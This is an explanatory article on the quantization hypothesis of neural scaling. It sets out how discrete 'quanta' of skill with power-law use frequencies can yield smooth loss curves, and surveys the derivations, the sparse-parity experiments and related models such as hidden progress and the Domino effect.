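# Quanta of skill: the quantization hypothesis of neural scaling and model-derived units of task

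## What are quanta of skill, and what were they proposed to explain?

The quantization hypothesis of neural scaling is a conjecture about what neural networks learn as they get larger and train on more data. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and two colleagues at MIT proposed that a network's competence consists of many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, called quanta. A network has either learned a given quantum or not, and a larger network differs from a smaller one mainly in having learned more of them. They wanted to reconcile two facts about language models: average performance improves smoothly and predictably with size, yet particular abilities seem to appear abruptly. They took the name from Max Planck's assumption of 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. It is unrelated to the more common use of "quantization" in machine learning, which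 means storing a network's numbers at low precision.

### Loss, gradients and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It receives text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. It uses the tokens so far (the context) to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next.

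The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if the logarithm is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, and a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits. To select tokens that a model predicts confidently and correctly, Michaud and colleagues required a loss below 0.1 nats, which means a probability above roughly 90 percent. Most statements about how well a model predicts refer to its mean loss, which is the average over a large number of tokens.

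The model's predictions depend on its parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. For any token, a researcher can calculate how the loss would change if each parameter moved by a tiny amount. The gradient is the list of these rates of change, with one entry per parameter. Training computes gradients and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, many thousands of times over. After training, the gradient still shows which parameters a particular prediction is sensitive to, and Michaud and colleagues used this to search for quanta.

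A scaling law is an empirical regularity that relates a model's mean loss to its size, the amount of training data or the length of training. Many studies have found that the relation is close to a power law. For the number of parameters N, this is L ∝ N^(−α_N), where L is the mean loss and α_N is the scaling exponent, and it appears as a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. The exponents for language models are small. Michaud and colleagues measured α_N ≈ 0.083 on the smaller members of Pythia, a family of models of different sizes that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same data. An earlier, much-cited measurement by Kaplan and colleagues gave 0.076. At 0.083, ten times as many parameters reduce the loss by about 17 percent, and halving the loss would take about four thousand times as many. Because the relation is regular, developers can forecast a model's mean loss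 before they build it.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

A model's mean loss does not show which abilities it has. In 2022 Wei and colleagues documented tasks on which small models performed badly and larger ones suddenly did well, a pattern now called emergence. The term also covers sharp rises in performance during the training of a single model. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) noted in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* that many benchmark scores jump while cross-entropy falls smoothly, and that the smooth curve does not explain the jumps. Some researchers doubt that the jumps are real and attribute them to how benchmarks are scored. Those who accept the jumps need a theory that explains both them and the smooth fall in mean loss.

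One possible explanation had already appeared in an online research post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), which examined very small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, as they learned simple algorithmic tasks. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get unseen examples right. The post connected this to what Nanda called phase changes, in which the loss on a task plateaus, drops quickly, and levels off again. When a network learned to add five-digit numbers, the overall loss curve had several small bumps. When the loss was separated by digit, each of the answer's six digits had its own abrupt drop.

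Nanda's explanation rested on the idea of a circuit, a set of connected components inside a network that carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction circuit. If the sequence A B C occurred earlier in a text and the text now reads A B, the circuit predicts C, whatever A, B and C are. In the simplest case it needs two parts, one that passes along information about the preceding token and one that looks up what followed last time. Neither part is much use without the other, so early in training the gradient strengthens each only weakly. As one part develops, the other becomes more useful, so the gradient strengthens both faster and the circuit forms quickly. Nanda also speculated that such phase changes are everywhere, and that large models consist of many circuits that form at different times. The total loss would then be a sum of many small drops and would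 look smooth. Scaling laws might follow from the statistical distribution of circuits.

The post left those statistics unspecified. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge two strong influences: Nanda's conjecture and the finding by Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic that induction circuits form abruptly during training. Michaud and colleagues added a definite assumption about the distribution, from which a power law for the loss follows.

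### The definition of a quantum

Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as "an indivisible computational module" that retrieves a fact, implements an algorithm or corresponds to some other basic skill. Continuing a conversation between two physicists, for example, requires a lot of physics. Continuing "2534 + 7261 =" requires a way of adding, since memorising the answers to all sums of that size would be very inefficient. In an interview, *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud gave a simpler example, the knowledge that a comma often follows the word "however". Even small language models have learned this because it is useful so often.

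The definition of a quantum covers two things: a part of the prediction problem that any good predictor of text has to master, and a module in a particular network's parameters. The hypothesis treats these as matching, so that the problem has a fixed stock of quanta and networks of different sizes acquire the same ones. This is a substantial claim, because two networks could both predict the comma after "however" by quite different internal means, and a larger network might replace a small network's method instead of keeping it and adding to it. Michaud and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that scaling "totally changes what networks learn".

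Training shifts a neural network's continuous parameters by tiny amounts, and Michaud granted in the interview that nothing in the network is fundamentally discrete. One could define the distance between the network's current parameters and a setting that implements, say, the induction circuit, and watch this distance shrink steadily during training. But the parts of an algorithm have to fit together before it lowers the loss, and the period in which it half works is short, so for most of training it is effectively either absent or present. Michaud contrasted this picture with another, in which a network approximates one smooth function and a bigger network approximates it at finer resolution. He said he was not sure which picture is right for language.

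### The three conjectures

Michaud and colleagues divide their hypothesis into three conjectures, labelled QH1 to QH3.

- **QH1:** Many natural prediction problems break down into a list of distinct pieces of knowledge, computations or skills. A model has either learned each of these or it has not, and which ones it has learned determines its performance.
- **QH2:** Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so they have a natural order, the Q Sequence. A well-trained network learns them in that order. Scaling therefore only moves the network further along the sequence, and its performance depends on how many quanta it has learned.
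- **QH3:** The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law. The use frequency p_k is the fraction of samples on which the k-th quantum helps prediction, and it falls off as p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)), for some positive number α.

A "sample" is one token to be predicted, together with its context. Under QH3, if α is 0.083, the exponent measured on the Pythia models, the tenth quantum is useful about one twelfth as often as the first, and the hundredth about one hundred and fiftieth as often. The frequencies fall slowly, so a long tail of rare skills stays worth learning. In Michaud's illustration, a network that can hold only a few quanta should use its capacity for basic grammar, while a much larger one also has room for the fact that a certain physicist works at a certain university, which might help with one token in a million or a billion. The abrupt drops from single quanta average out to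 a smooth curve, whose exponent depends on the exponent in QH3.

One could accept some of the conjectures without the rest. QH1 alone does not imply power laws. If the use frequencies had some other distribution, networks could still learn in discrete steps, but the mean loss would follow a different curve. QH2 is also a simplification, since how much a quantum lowers the mean loss depends on both how often it helps and how much it helps each time. A rare skill that saves many bits could in principle come before a common one that saves few. The basic version of the mathematical model assumes that every quantum gives the same saving whenever it applies, so the order of usefulness matches the order of frequency. It also treats quanta as independent. Michaud and colleagues concede that some quanta may depend on others, in which case a dependency graph would describe the order of learning better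 than a single ranked list.

### Monogenic and polygenic samples

The simplest form of the theory assumes that each prediction relies on at most one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call samples that fit this assumption monogenic, and samples on which several quanta affect the prediction polygenic. The terms come from genetics, where monogenic traits such as cystic fibrosis depend on a single gene and polygenic traits depend on many.

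If the hypothesis holds, this distinction should be visible when the loss on a single token in a document is plotted against model size. For a monogenic sample, the loss should stay high until models are large enough to learn the relevant quantum, and then drop. For a polygenic sample, it should fall in several places as successive quanta each make a small contribution, and with enough quanta the curve will look gradual. Michaud and colleagues found both shapes among the Pythia models. Their example of a sharp drop comes from a news report about politicians in Delhi, and that of a gradual decline from a gardener's complaint that worms had spoiled the plums. In the interview, Michaud said that the sharp curves seemed more often to involve facts. For the gradual ones, he was unsure whether any single piece of knowledge would determine the prediction, and said that many rough heuristics might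 be contributing together.

Predictions of most of the tokens they inspected improved at more than one model size. If quanta exist, most natural text is therefore polygenic, and the monogenic sample is a convenient simplification. The two labels are not evidence for quanta, because a gradual curve would also appear if learning had no discrete steps.

### Which inputs belong to one task?

Besides explaining scaling, the hypothesis was meant to help with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network computes its outputs. Michaud and colleagues compare their picture to Marvin Minsky's book *Society of Mind*, in which a mind is made up of many simple "agents" that have no minds of their own. If a network is made up of quanta in this way, understanding it amounts to listing its quanta and finding out how each works.

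Such a list could also help researchers choose what to study. In a talk also titled *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud (2023) described two common ways to begin. Some researchers pick a component, such as a neuron, and ask what it does across many inputs. Others pick a behaviour and look for the components responsible. In both cases a person chooses the starting point. Michaud and colleagues instead wanted to find "the right things to try to understand mechanistically" by automatically searching the whole range of text that a model predicts.

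One of their results shows what is at stake. They grouped tokens according to the similarity of the gradients that the tokens produced in a small Pythia model, without telling the procedure anything about subject matter. They gave one of the resulting groups, Cluster 50, the label "incrementing numerical sequences". Michaud and colleagues print five samples from it:

- a track list of songs by Simón Díaz, which has reached number 07;
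- a court opinion that sets out a city's arguments as (1), (2), (3) and (4);
- the table of contents of a religious book, with its chapters in order;
- a dental scale that runs from 0 for a sound tooth up to 6;
- a piece of program code that assigns the constants 0x0a, 0x0b and so on up to 0x0f.

Grouping these five texts by the model's gradients puts them all together, though a person would probably sort them by subject into music, law, publishing, dentistry and programming. Even someone sorting by skill might separate the code, because it counts in hexadecimal and the next symbol after "e" is a letter.

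Human categories can also be too broad. A model might recall the answer to 2 + 2 as a stored fact but compute 2534 + 7261 by a procedure. "Arithmetic" would then cover at least two things that the model does, and a study of one would be a poor guide to the other.

Task individuation is the problem of deciding which inputs count as instances of the same task. It matters because interpretability researchers usually study a handful of prompts and hope their findings generalize. Suppose a researcher traces how the model gets from 06 to 07 in the track list. The explanation applies to the court opinion only if the model handles both in the same way. If it uses a different mechanism for numbers in brackets, the explanation is correct for track lists but wrong for legal prose, and describing both tasks as "continuing a numbered list" would hide the error. Similarly, in safety research, identifying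 how a model refuses one harmful request explains other refusals only to the extent that they use the same mechanism.

The five samples in cluster 50 do not necessarily share a mechanism. Michaud and colleagues call gradient similarity a crude proxy for a shared mechanism, and they present their clusters as examples of skills for others to investigate. Some tokens are also polygenic, meaning that they depend on several quanta. A polygenic token belongs to several tasks at once, and there may be no single right answer to which task it is an instance of. If every token depended on only one quantum, the quanta would divide all text into tasks with no overlap.

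## How can skills learned all at once produce a smooth loss curve?

The Quantization Model, the mathematical form of the hypothesis, starts by assuming that every token is monogenic. Each quantum then has its own share of the text, and the mean loss is a sum weighted by those shares. Michaud and colleagues use this to show how many abrupt gains can add up to a power law.

### Adding up what the network has not learned

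The use frequencies have to sum to 1, which turns QH3 into an equation:

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

The divisor ζ(α+1), a value of the Riemann zeta function, is the sum 1 + 2^(−(α+1)) + 3^(−(α+1)) + … . Suppose that the loss on a token is b before the network learns the relevant quantum and a afterwards, with the same a and b for every quantum. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has loss a on the tokens that use them and loss b on all the others. Its mean loss is

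L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + …)

The sum in brackets is the fraction of tokens whose quantum the network still lacks. For large n, an integral approximates this sum closely and gives

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) × n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1))

As n grows, the loss approaches a, so a is the irreducible loss L_∞. The reducible loss, L_n − L_∞, is proportional to n^(−α).

Suppose a network that has learned n quanta doubles that number. The n quanta between rank n and rank 2n each have a frequency of very roughly n^(−(α+1)), so together they cover a share of the text proportional to n^(−α). The share still unlearned at rank n is also proportional to n^(−α). Every doubling therefore removes the same fraction of the reducible loss, however many quanta the network already has, so the reducible loss plotted against n is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The fraction depends on the exponent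 α, and is about 6 percent if α is 0.083 and about 24 percent if α is 0.4.

The curve is still a series of steps. When the network learns the n-th quantum, the loss on that quantum's tokens falls from b to a at once. But those tokens are so rare that the mean reducible loss falls by only about α/n of its current value. With α at 0.083, the thousandth quantum removes less than one part in ten thousand of the reducible loss, which is too small a step to see on a plot of the mean.

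### From quanta to parameters, data and training time

Developers control a network's size, data and training time, but they don't directly set the number of quanta it learns. Michaud and colleagues relate each of these resources to that number with a separate argument, which assumes that the other resources are plentiful.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that every quantum takes up the same capacity, C parameters. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta, so n, the number of quanta it learns, is proportional to N. The reducible loss is therefore proportional to N^(−α), and the parameter exponent α_N equals α.

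For data scaling, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" considers a network that passes over the same training set many times and needs at least τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A training set of D samples contains about D × p_k examples of the k-th quantum. The network can learn quanta up to the one for which this number just reaches τ, so the number learned, n, is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). The data exponent α_D is therefore α/(α+1), which is smaller than α. If α is 0.4, the thousandth quantum helps with about one token in 49,000. If learning it takes 100 examples, the training set needs about 4.9 million tokens. Learning ten times as many quanta would take 25 times as much data, because the additional quanta are rarer than the ones before them.

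Training time can also limit how many quanta a network learns, especially when it sees each piece of text only once. A quantum that is seldom useful contributes little to the average gradient, so Michaud and colleagues suggest that the number of steps needed to learn it may be proportional to 1/p_k. If the first quantum takes T steps, the n-th takes T × n^(α+1), and S steps are enough to learn (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta. This gives α_S = α/(α+1), the same exponent as for data. The calculation assumes that the network learns all the quanta in parallel. If it had to finish one before starting the next, the learning times would add up and the exponent would be only α/(α+2).

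The consequences depend heavily on α. The table compares the Pythia exponent of 0.083 with 0.4, a value that Michaud and colleagues used in a synthetic problem.

| | α = 0.083 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss left after 1,000 quanta | 54% | 5% |
| Reducible loss left after 1 million quanta | 30% | 0.3% |
| Increase in quanta, or in parameters, that halves the reducible loss | about 4,200 times | about 5.7 times |
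| Increase in samples, or in training steps, that halves it | about 8,500 times | about 11 times |

The figures for halving follow from the exponents. Halving n^(−α) requires increasing n by a factor of 2^(1/α). For data and steps, the factor is 2^((α+1)/α), which is twice as large.

The separate arguments do not cover the case where parameters and data are both scarce, a gap that Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. In their model, a bigger network only has room for more quanta, whereas in practice bigger networks also learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) repeats the derivation and combines the two arguments in a law where parameters and data both limit the number of learned quanta.

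### How many examples does a skill need?

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) had already derived the data exponent α/(α+1) for one of the simplest possible learners, which only memorises. Each item in Hutter's model has a feature, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each feature has one fixed correct label. The learner recalls the label if it has seen the feature before and otherwise makes an error. One example is enough to learn a feature, so the model corresponds to a threshold of τ = 1.

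Let θ_i be the probability that an example has feature i. After n examples, the expected error is the sum over all features of θ_i × (1 − θ_i)^n. Each term is the probability that feature i appears in the next example but in none of the first n. The learner has almost certainly seen features much more common than one in n, so most of the error comes from features with frequencies around 1/n or lower. When the frequencies follow the power law θ_i ∝ i^(−(α+1)), the error falls as n^(−α/(α+1)).

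Hutter did not know whether this relation between the two exponents was an artefact of his model. Michaud and colleagues reach the same relation from a different learning rule, so it does not depend on learning from a single example. Both derivations require a fixed list of things to learn. Hutter pointed out that real inputs rarely repeat exactly, so a realistic learner has to treat similar inputs alike. If it sorted them into cells fixed in advance, his analysis would nearly carry over. He thought it more plausible that the sorting changes with the amount of data, which would affect the scaling. The quanta in the Quantization Model are fixed cells, so the derivation does not apply as it stands if a network redraws the boundaries between its skills as it learns.

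According to Michaud and colleagues, a threshold τ well above 1 makes the scaling curve less noisy than in Hutter's model. The number of examples of a quantum in a training set depends partly on chance, and chance matters less when counts are large. If examples arrive independently, a quantum with an expected count of 1 is missing from 37 percent of training sets. With τ = 1, a quantum has a 5 percent chance of being learned when its expected count is about 0.05, and a 95 percent chance when it is about 3. Chance largely decides which quanta are learned within this nearly sixtyfold range of frequencies. With τ = 100, the corresponding range is only about 84 to 117 expected examples, so the boundary between learned and unlearned quanta is much sharper.

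A higher threshold τ also makes the order of learning more regular. If one quantum is twice as common as another, the rarer one comes first a third of the time with τ = 1. With τ = 100, the chance that it reaches the threshold first is less than one in a million. The fixed order in QH2 would hardly hold for individual networks if a single example were enough to learn a quantum. Learning the same quanta takes τ times as many samples as it would with τ = 1, but the exponent stays the same.

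In Hutter's model, a single long run is enough to give a smooth curve if one averages the error over the whole run, because the noise then shrinks relative to the mean. Hutter found that a large and growing number of runs would have to be averaged if one measured only the error on the next item, which is extremely noisy because it can only be 0 or 1. The more regular learning order is therefore a better reason to prefer a high threshold than the reduction in noise. Another reason is that text is unpredictable, and Hutter noted that when labels are noisy, a learner can no longer rely on one remembered example and has to average or take a majority.

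### Which assumptions does the result depend on?

The easiest assumption to relax is that every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount. Michaud and colleagues try two alternatives in an appendix. In one, learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the correct token by a fixed factor. The loss before learning then differs between quanta, but learning a quantum always reduces it by the logarithm of that factor, so the power law is unchanged.

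In the other case, a network that lacks a quantum falls back on the overall frequency of the token, so the loss is −log p_k before learning and zero afterwards. Learning a rare quantum therefore reduces the loss on the tokens that need it by more than learning a common one does. The reducible loss contains an extra term proportional to n^(−α) × log n, which Michaud and colleagues describe as a small logarithmic correction, but it is not so small when the exponent is as low as that of language models. With α at 0.083 and a million quanta learned, their formula gives a local slope of about 0.047. Estimating α from that slope would give little more than half the true value, even though the curve would look much like a power law.

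Quanta can differ randomly in how much they reduce the loss and how many parameters they need without changing the exponent, as long as the averages stay constant along the sequence. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Olmo Hybrid*, a paper on a new design for language models. They also showed that replacing the sum with an integral causes a relative error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

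The exponent does change if the capacity each skill needs follows a trend along the sequence. Rarer skills might, for instance, be more complicated and need more room. If the k-th quantum needs capacity proportional to k^δ, then n quanta need a total proportional to n^(1+δ), and the parameter exponent drops from α to α/(1+δ). *Effective Frontiers* (2026) allows for this by letting the number of patterns a network can learn grow more slowly than its number of parameters, for example because gradient-based learning is inefficient. The loss still follows a power law, but its exponent no longer directly shows how often the network uses each skill. Michaud and colleagues rely on that connection between exponent and frequency when they compare their clusters with the scaling curve.

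The number of parameters each skill needs could also change the order of learning. Merrill and colleagues remark that when capacity is limited, the best policy is to start with whatever reduces loss the most per parameter. A common skill that needs many parameters might then be learned later.

The explanation depends much more on the use frequencies following a power law. Hutter showed that if the data contain a finite number of equally common features, the error falls exponentially. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error follows a power law, but with an exponent of 1, far steeper than experiments usually find. Small exponents require a long tail of rare features, and the power law continues only if that tail does not run out. When Hutter used the actual word frequencies of a book, in which more than half of the words occur only once, a power law fitted the learning curve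 reasonably well at first. With more data, the error fell faster than the power law, because a real text has a finite vocabulary.

Power-law frequencies in the data also may not determine the exponent. *Learning curves theory of hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* analyses artificial languages generated by grammars in which some production rules are much more common than others. In classification, the rule frequencies control the exponent, as in Hutter's model. In next-token prediction, which is what language models do, the exponent depends only on the grammar's hierarchical structure. Natural language may behave differently from these grammars, but the result is a reason not to infer QH3 just from the power-law frequencies of words and topics.

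Discreteness is the only assumption that the power law does not need. If the loss on each quantum's tokens fell gradually, beginning when the network had reached half the quantum's rank in the sequence and ending at twice its rank, the mean reducible loss would still be proportional to n^(−α), with a different constant in front. The same is true of any gradual transition whose width grows in proportion to the rank. So although abrupt learning can produce a smooth loss curve, the curve is not evidence of abrupt learning. Such evidence has to come from individual tokens or from inside the network.

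### Skills that a network never learns

Some quanta might be impossible for a network to learn, whatever its size. Transformers cannot robustly represent certain computations that require tracking a changing state over many steps. The Olmo Hybrid model replaces most of the transformer's attention layers with recurrent ones, which carry a memory forward through the text, and it can represent more of these computations. Merrill and colleagues considered unlearnable quanta because they wanted to know how a wider range of possible computations would affect the scaling law.

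In one extension of the Quantization Model, each quantum has a probability ε of being one that the architecture cannot properly express. The network may still learn an approximation, which can reduce the loss by less, use more parameters or require more examples. None of these effects changes the scaling exponents, but an approximation that reduces the loss by less leaves a higher irreducible loss. In the extreme case, which Michaud also explored briefly in 2026, the network cannot learn these quanta at all.

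In the extreme case, the network never learns some of the quanta, for example one in every M, with ranks M, 2M, 3M and so on. Their combined use frequency is exactly M^(−(α+1)), because factoring this term out of the sum of their frequencies leaves the sum over all quanta, which is 1. The loss on tokens that need these quanta stays at b, so the floor of the curve rises by (b − a) × M^(−(α+1)). The frequencies of the remaining quanta follow a power law with the same exponent as before, so the loss still approaches the higher floor as n^(−α). With M = 10 and α = 0.083, the floor rises by about 8.3 percent of b − a.

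A second network that misses ranks 11, 21, 31 and so on has no missing skill in common with the first, yet their exponents are identical and their floors differ by only about a tenth of a percent of b − a. A developer could not tell the two networks apart from their mean loss. The developer also could not be sure that either network lacked anything, because text is partly unpredictable and nobody knows independently how high the floor should be. A model can therefore follow its predicted scaling curve perfectly while missing a tenth of all the skills, and nobody can tell from the curve which ones are missing.

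Comparing two architectures on the same data can tell us a little more, because the text is equally unpredictable for both. Merrill and colleagues fitted scaling laws to transformers and hybrid models and found no statistically clear difference in the floors or, as their theory predicts, in the exponents. When they fixed the exponents at the same values for both architectures, the constant that multiplies the data term was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. They concluded that the best fit among the possibilities in their theory was one in which a transformer eventually learns the skills it expresses poorly, but needs more examples of them. They cautioned that more precise estimates, especially of the floor, could change this conclusion.

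## Does the model hold when the skills are built into the data?

Nobody has a list of the quanta in natural text, so it is hard to check whether a language model learns them in order, starting with the most frequently used. Michaud and colleagues therefore first tested their theory on an artificial dataset, multitask sparse parity, for which they chose the skills and how often each one appeared.

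### A dataset of parity problems

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. In a sparse parity problem, only a few of the input bits matter, and the network must learn which ones from examples. Multitask sparse parity combines many of these problems, called subtasks, each with its own relevant bits. Each input starts with the control bits, exactly one of which is 1, and the position of that 1 identifies the subtask. The task bits that follow are random.

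A small version could have three subtasks and six task bits. Suppose that subtask 1 depends on task bits 2, 3 and 4, and subtask 2 on task bits 1, 3 and 6. The same task bits can then have different answers:

| Control bits | Task bits | Relevant bits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 1 0 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 1 0 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

Knowing two of the three relevant bits doesn't help predict the parity, since the third is equally likely to flip it or leave it unchanged. A network that has not learned a subtask can only guess, which gives a loss of 1 bit. After the network learns the subtask, its loss on that subtask is close to zero.

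Much of the Quantization Hypothesis is therefore true of this dataset by construction. The subtasks are separate, every sample is monogenic, and the frequencies follow a power law. The open questions are whether networks learn the subtasks in order of frequency, as QH2 claims, and whether the loss scales with the predicted exponents.

### What matched the theory and what did not

In the main experiment, α was 0.4 and each of the 500 subtasks was the parity of 3 of the 100 task bits. The most common subtask then accounts for about 35 percent of the samples and the rarest for about one in 17,000. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, using Adam, a common optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into parameter changes). Training ran for up to 200,000 steps, each on a batch of 20,000 fresh samples. To study data scaling, they instead trained repeatedly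 on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million samples and recorded the lowest loss each network reached on unseen samples.

The mean loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, data and training steps. On each subtask the loss stayed flat and then dropped, and the drops came roughly in order of subtask frequency. Scaling with parameters was noisier than scaling with data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's random initial parameters affect which subtasks it learns. Their data-scaling runs all used the same random seed, so they lacked this source of noise.

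The predicted exponents were less accurate. The theory assumes that learning a subtask takes a number of steps proportional to 1/p_k, but the measured time was closer to p_k^(−0.81), so rare subtasks were learned sooner than expected. The loss also fell faster during training, with α_S at about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. The faster learning of rare subtasks explains only part of this gap, since using p_k^(−0.81) in the derivation gives an α_S of about 0.35.

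The finite number of subtasks probably accounts for some of the rest. The derivation sums over infinitely many unlearned quanta, but here the sum stops at 500. When a network has learned 100 of the 500 subtasks, each further one removes a larger fraction of the remaining loss than it would in an infinite list, so the local exponent in n is about 0.84 instead of 0.4. This explanation would also fit the results for data. At small α, the measured α_D was well above the prediction, but the number of subtasks learned, including those learned after the test loss reached its minimum, grew about as predicted. Michaud and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to stopping at that minimum.

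A finite list does not explain the results for parameters, since α_N was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. Michaud and colleagues suspect that a network's size affects both how much it can hold and how well it trains.

The experiment is good evidence that many abrupt gains can produce a smooth curve in a real network, which had previously been shown only by calculation. It is much weaker evidence for the formulas that connect the exponents. Gradient clustering on one of these networks only roughly recovered the known frequencies.

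### Hidden progress during the plateau

The flat part of each subtask's loss curve could mean that the network learns nothing until it finds the right bits by chance. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) had already investigated this for a single sparse parity problem. With 100 bits there are 161,700 possible sets of three, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so about 20 examples are enough in principle to identify the right set. The search is hard because a guess with one wrong bit agrees with the answers half the time, just like a guess with three wrong bits, so accuracy doesn't show whether a guess is close.

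Barak and colleagues tried fifteen network configurations on problems with 10 to 30 bits, of which 2 to 4 were relevant. Every combination of settings succeeded in at least a fifth of the trials for some learning rate, and most showed a long plateau followed by a rapid fall in error. Several observations count against a random search:

- The training time depended on the number of relevant bits k, growing roughly as a power of the input length n with an exponent proportional to k. Random initial parameters give no preference to functions of few bits, and a blind search through parameter settings would take time exponential in n.
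- In a million random trials, no network succeeded much earlier than usual. A random search would sometimes get lucky at the start.
- Networks with the same initial parameters took similar times even when they saw different samples, so the starting point mattered more than chance events during training.

Barak and colleagues' explanation is that the gradient, averaged over all inputs, differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits from the start of training. Each step amplifies the difference a little, but the network's answers improve only once the difference is large. For a simplified architecture, they proved that when training takes very small steps, the network's error is at least 49 percent for almost all the time before it succeeds.

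The loss can therefore change abruptly when a network learns a skill, even if the parameters move towards that skill steadily. This agrees with Michaud's own view that nothing in a network is fundamentally discrete. The abruptness also depends on the network, so the same parity problem would look like a quantum in one network and like gradual learning in another. In two configurations, with 100 or 1,000 hidden neurons and a polynomial in place of the usual activation function, the error started to fall immediately, without a plateau.

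### An exactly solvable model

Michaud and colleagues assumed that learning times were proportional to 1/p_k, without deriving this from how a network trains. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived it for a much simpler system. They represent the k-th subtask by a function g_k, which equals +1 or −1 according to the parity when control bit k is on, and 0 otherwise. Their model is the sum

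f = a_1 b_1 g_1 + a_2 b_2 g_2 + … + a_N b_N g_N

Training adjusts only the numbers a_k and b_k. Their product, R_k = a_k b_k, is the strength of the k-th skill, and the model has learned the skill when R_k reaches a target value S. The two factors stand for two layers in a network. The gradient for a_k is proportional to b_k, and the gradient for b_k is proportional to a_k, so growth in either speeds up growth in the other. This is similar to Nanda's account of how the two parts of an induction circuit form. With a single factor, the strength would rise fastest at the start and there would be no plateau.

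For a squared-error loss and very small steps, the strength after training time T is

R_k(T) / S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) × e^(−2η p_k S T))

where η is the learning rate and R_k(0) the small initial strength. This is an S-shaped curve, in which time and frequency appear only as the product p_k T. A skill that is half as common follows the same curve at half the speed, so its learning time is proportional to 1/p_k.

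Nam and colleagues recover the exponents of the Quantization Model from this formula and add one for compute, which they define as the number of parameters times the training time. With a fixed amount of compute, it is best to train just long enough to learn the N-th skill, the rarest that the model has room for. This takes time proportional to N^(α+1), so compute grows as N^(α+2). The loss falls as N^(−α), and therefore as compute to the power −α/(α+2).

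The model starts with the functions g_k, whereas a network has to discover them. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on one skill, the parity of 3 bits out of 32, and fitted one constant each for time, data and size. The network took about 22 times as long as the model, needed about 800 examples of the skill, and used about four hidden neurons for it. With these constants, they closely predicted when a network trained on five skills would learn each one. The learning times of a small transformer also followed the predicted power of k.

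The 800 examples support the assumption that the data threshold τ is well above 1. According to the fitted model, half the required examples should produce about 29 percent of the full skill strength. Real networks improved more abruptly, and Nam and colleagues speculate that a network treats a handful of examples of a rare skill as noise. Small networks followed the order of skill frequency less reliably, and some runs spent neurons on a rare skill before a more common one. The networks also took longer to perfect a skill than the model predicts, because the skill's several neurons each followed an S-curve at a different speed.

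### Skills that compete for the same update

The networks for the time predictions used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves every parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam rescales the steps so that parameters with small gradients still move substantially. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this difference affects the exponents. They used Adam to train a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one with a tenth of the weight of the other. The rarer task should have taken ten times as long to learn but took only about twice as long, and it began improving rapidly just as the network finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

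The explanation is easiest to see with SignGD, a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. The total gradient is the sum of the two tasks' gradients. As long as the common task's gradient is much larger, it determines nearly all the signs. Once the network has learned the common task, its gradient shrinks to almost nothing. The rare task's gradient then determines the signs, and the network takes full-size steps on that task, however rare it is.

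Liu and colleagues turn this into an equation in which the tasks compete for a shared resource. Let u_i be the part of skill i still to learn, starting at 1. Then

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + … + N_0)

where η is an effective learning rate and N_0 stands for resources that no skill uses, for example because of noise in the gradients. When N_0 is much larger than the other terms, each skill progresses independently in a time proportional to 1/p_i, as in the Quantization Model. When N_0 is zero and every skill is far more common than the next, the first skill takes the whole resource until it is complete, then the second does, and so on. This limiting case is the Domino model, in which every skill takes the same time t_0 and n skills take n × t_0.

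Liu and colleagues write the use frequencies as k^(−α), so their α is larger by 1 than the α of the Quantization Model. In the Quantization Model's notation, the Domino model predicts α_S = α, the same as the parameter exponent, whereas the Quantization Model predicts α/(α+1). Learning skills one after another can thus give a steeper curve than learning them in parallel. The lower exponent α/(α+2) for sequential learning rests on the assumption that rare skills take longer to learn, which isn't true in the Domino model.

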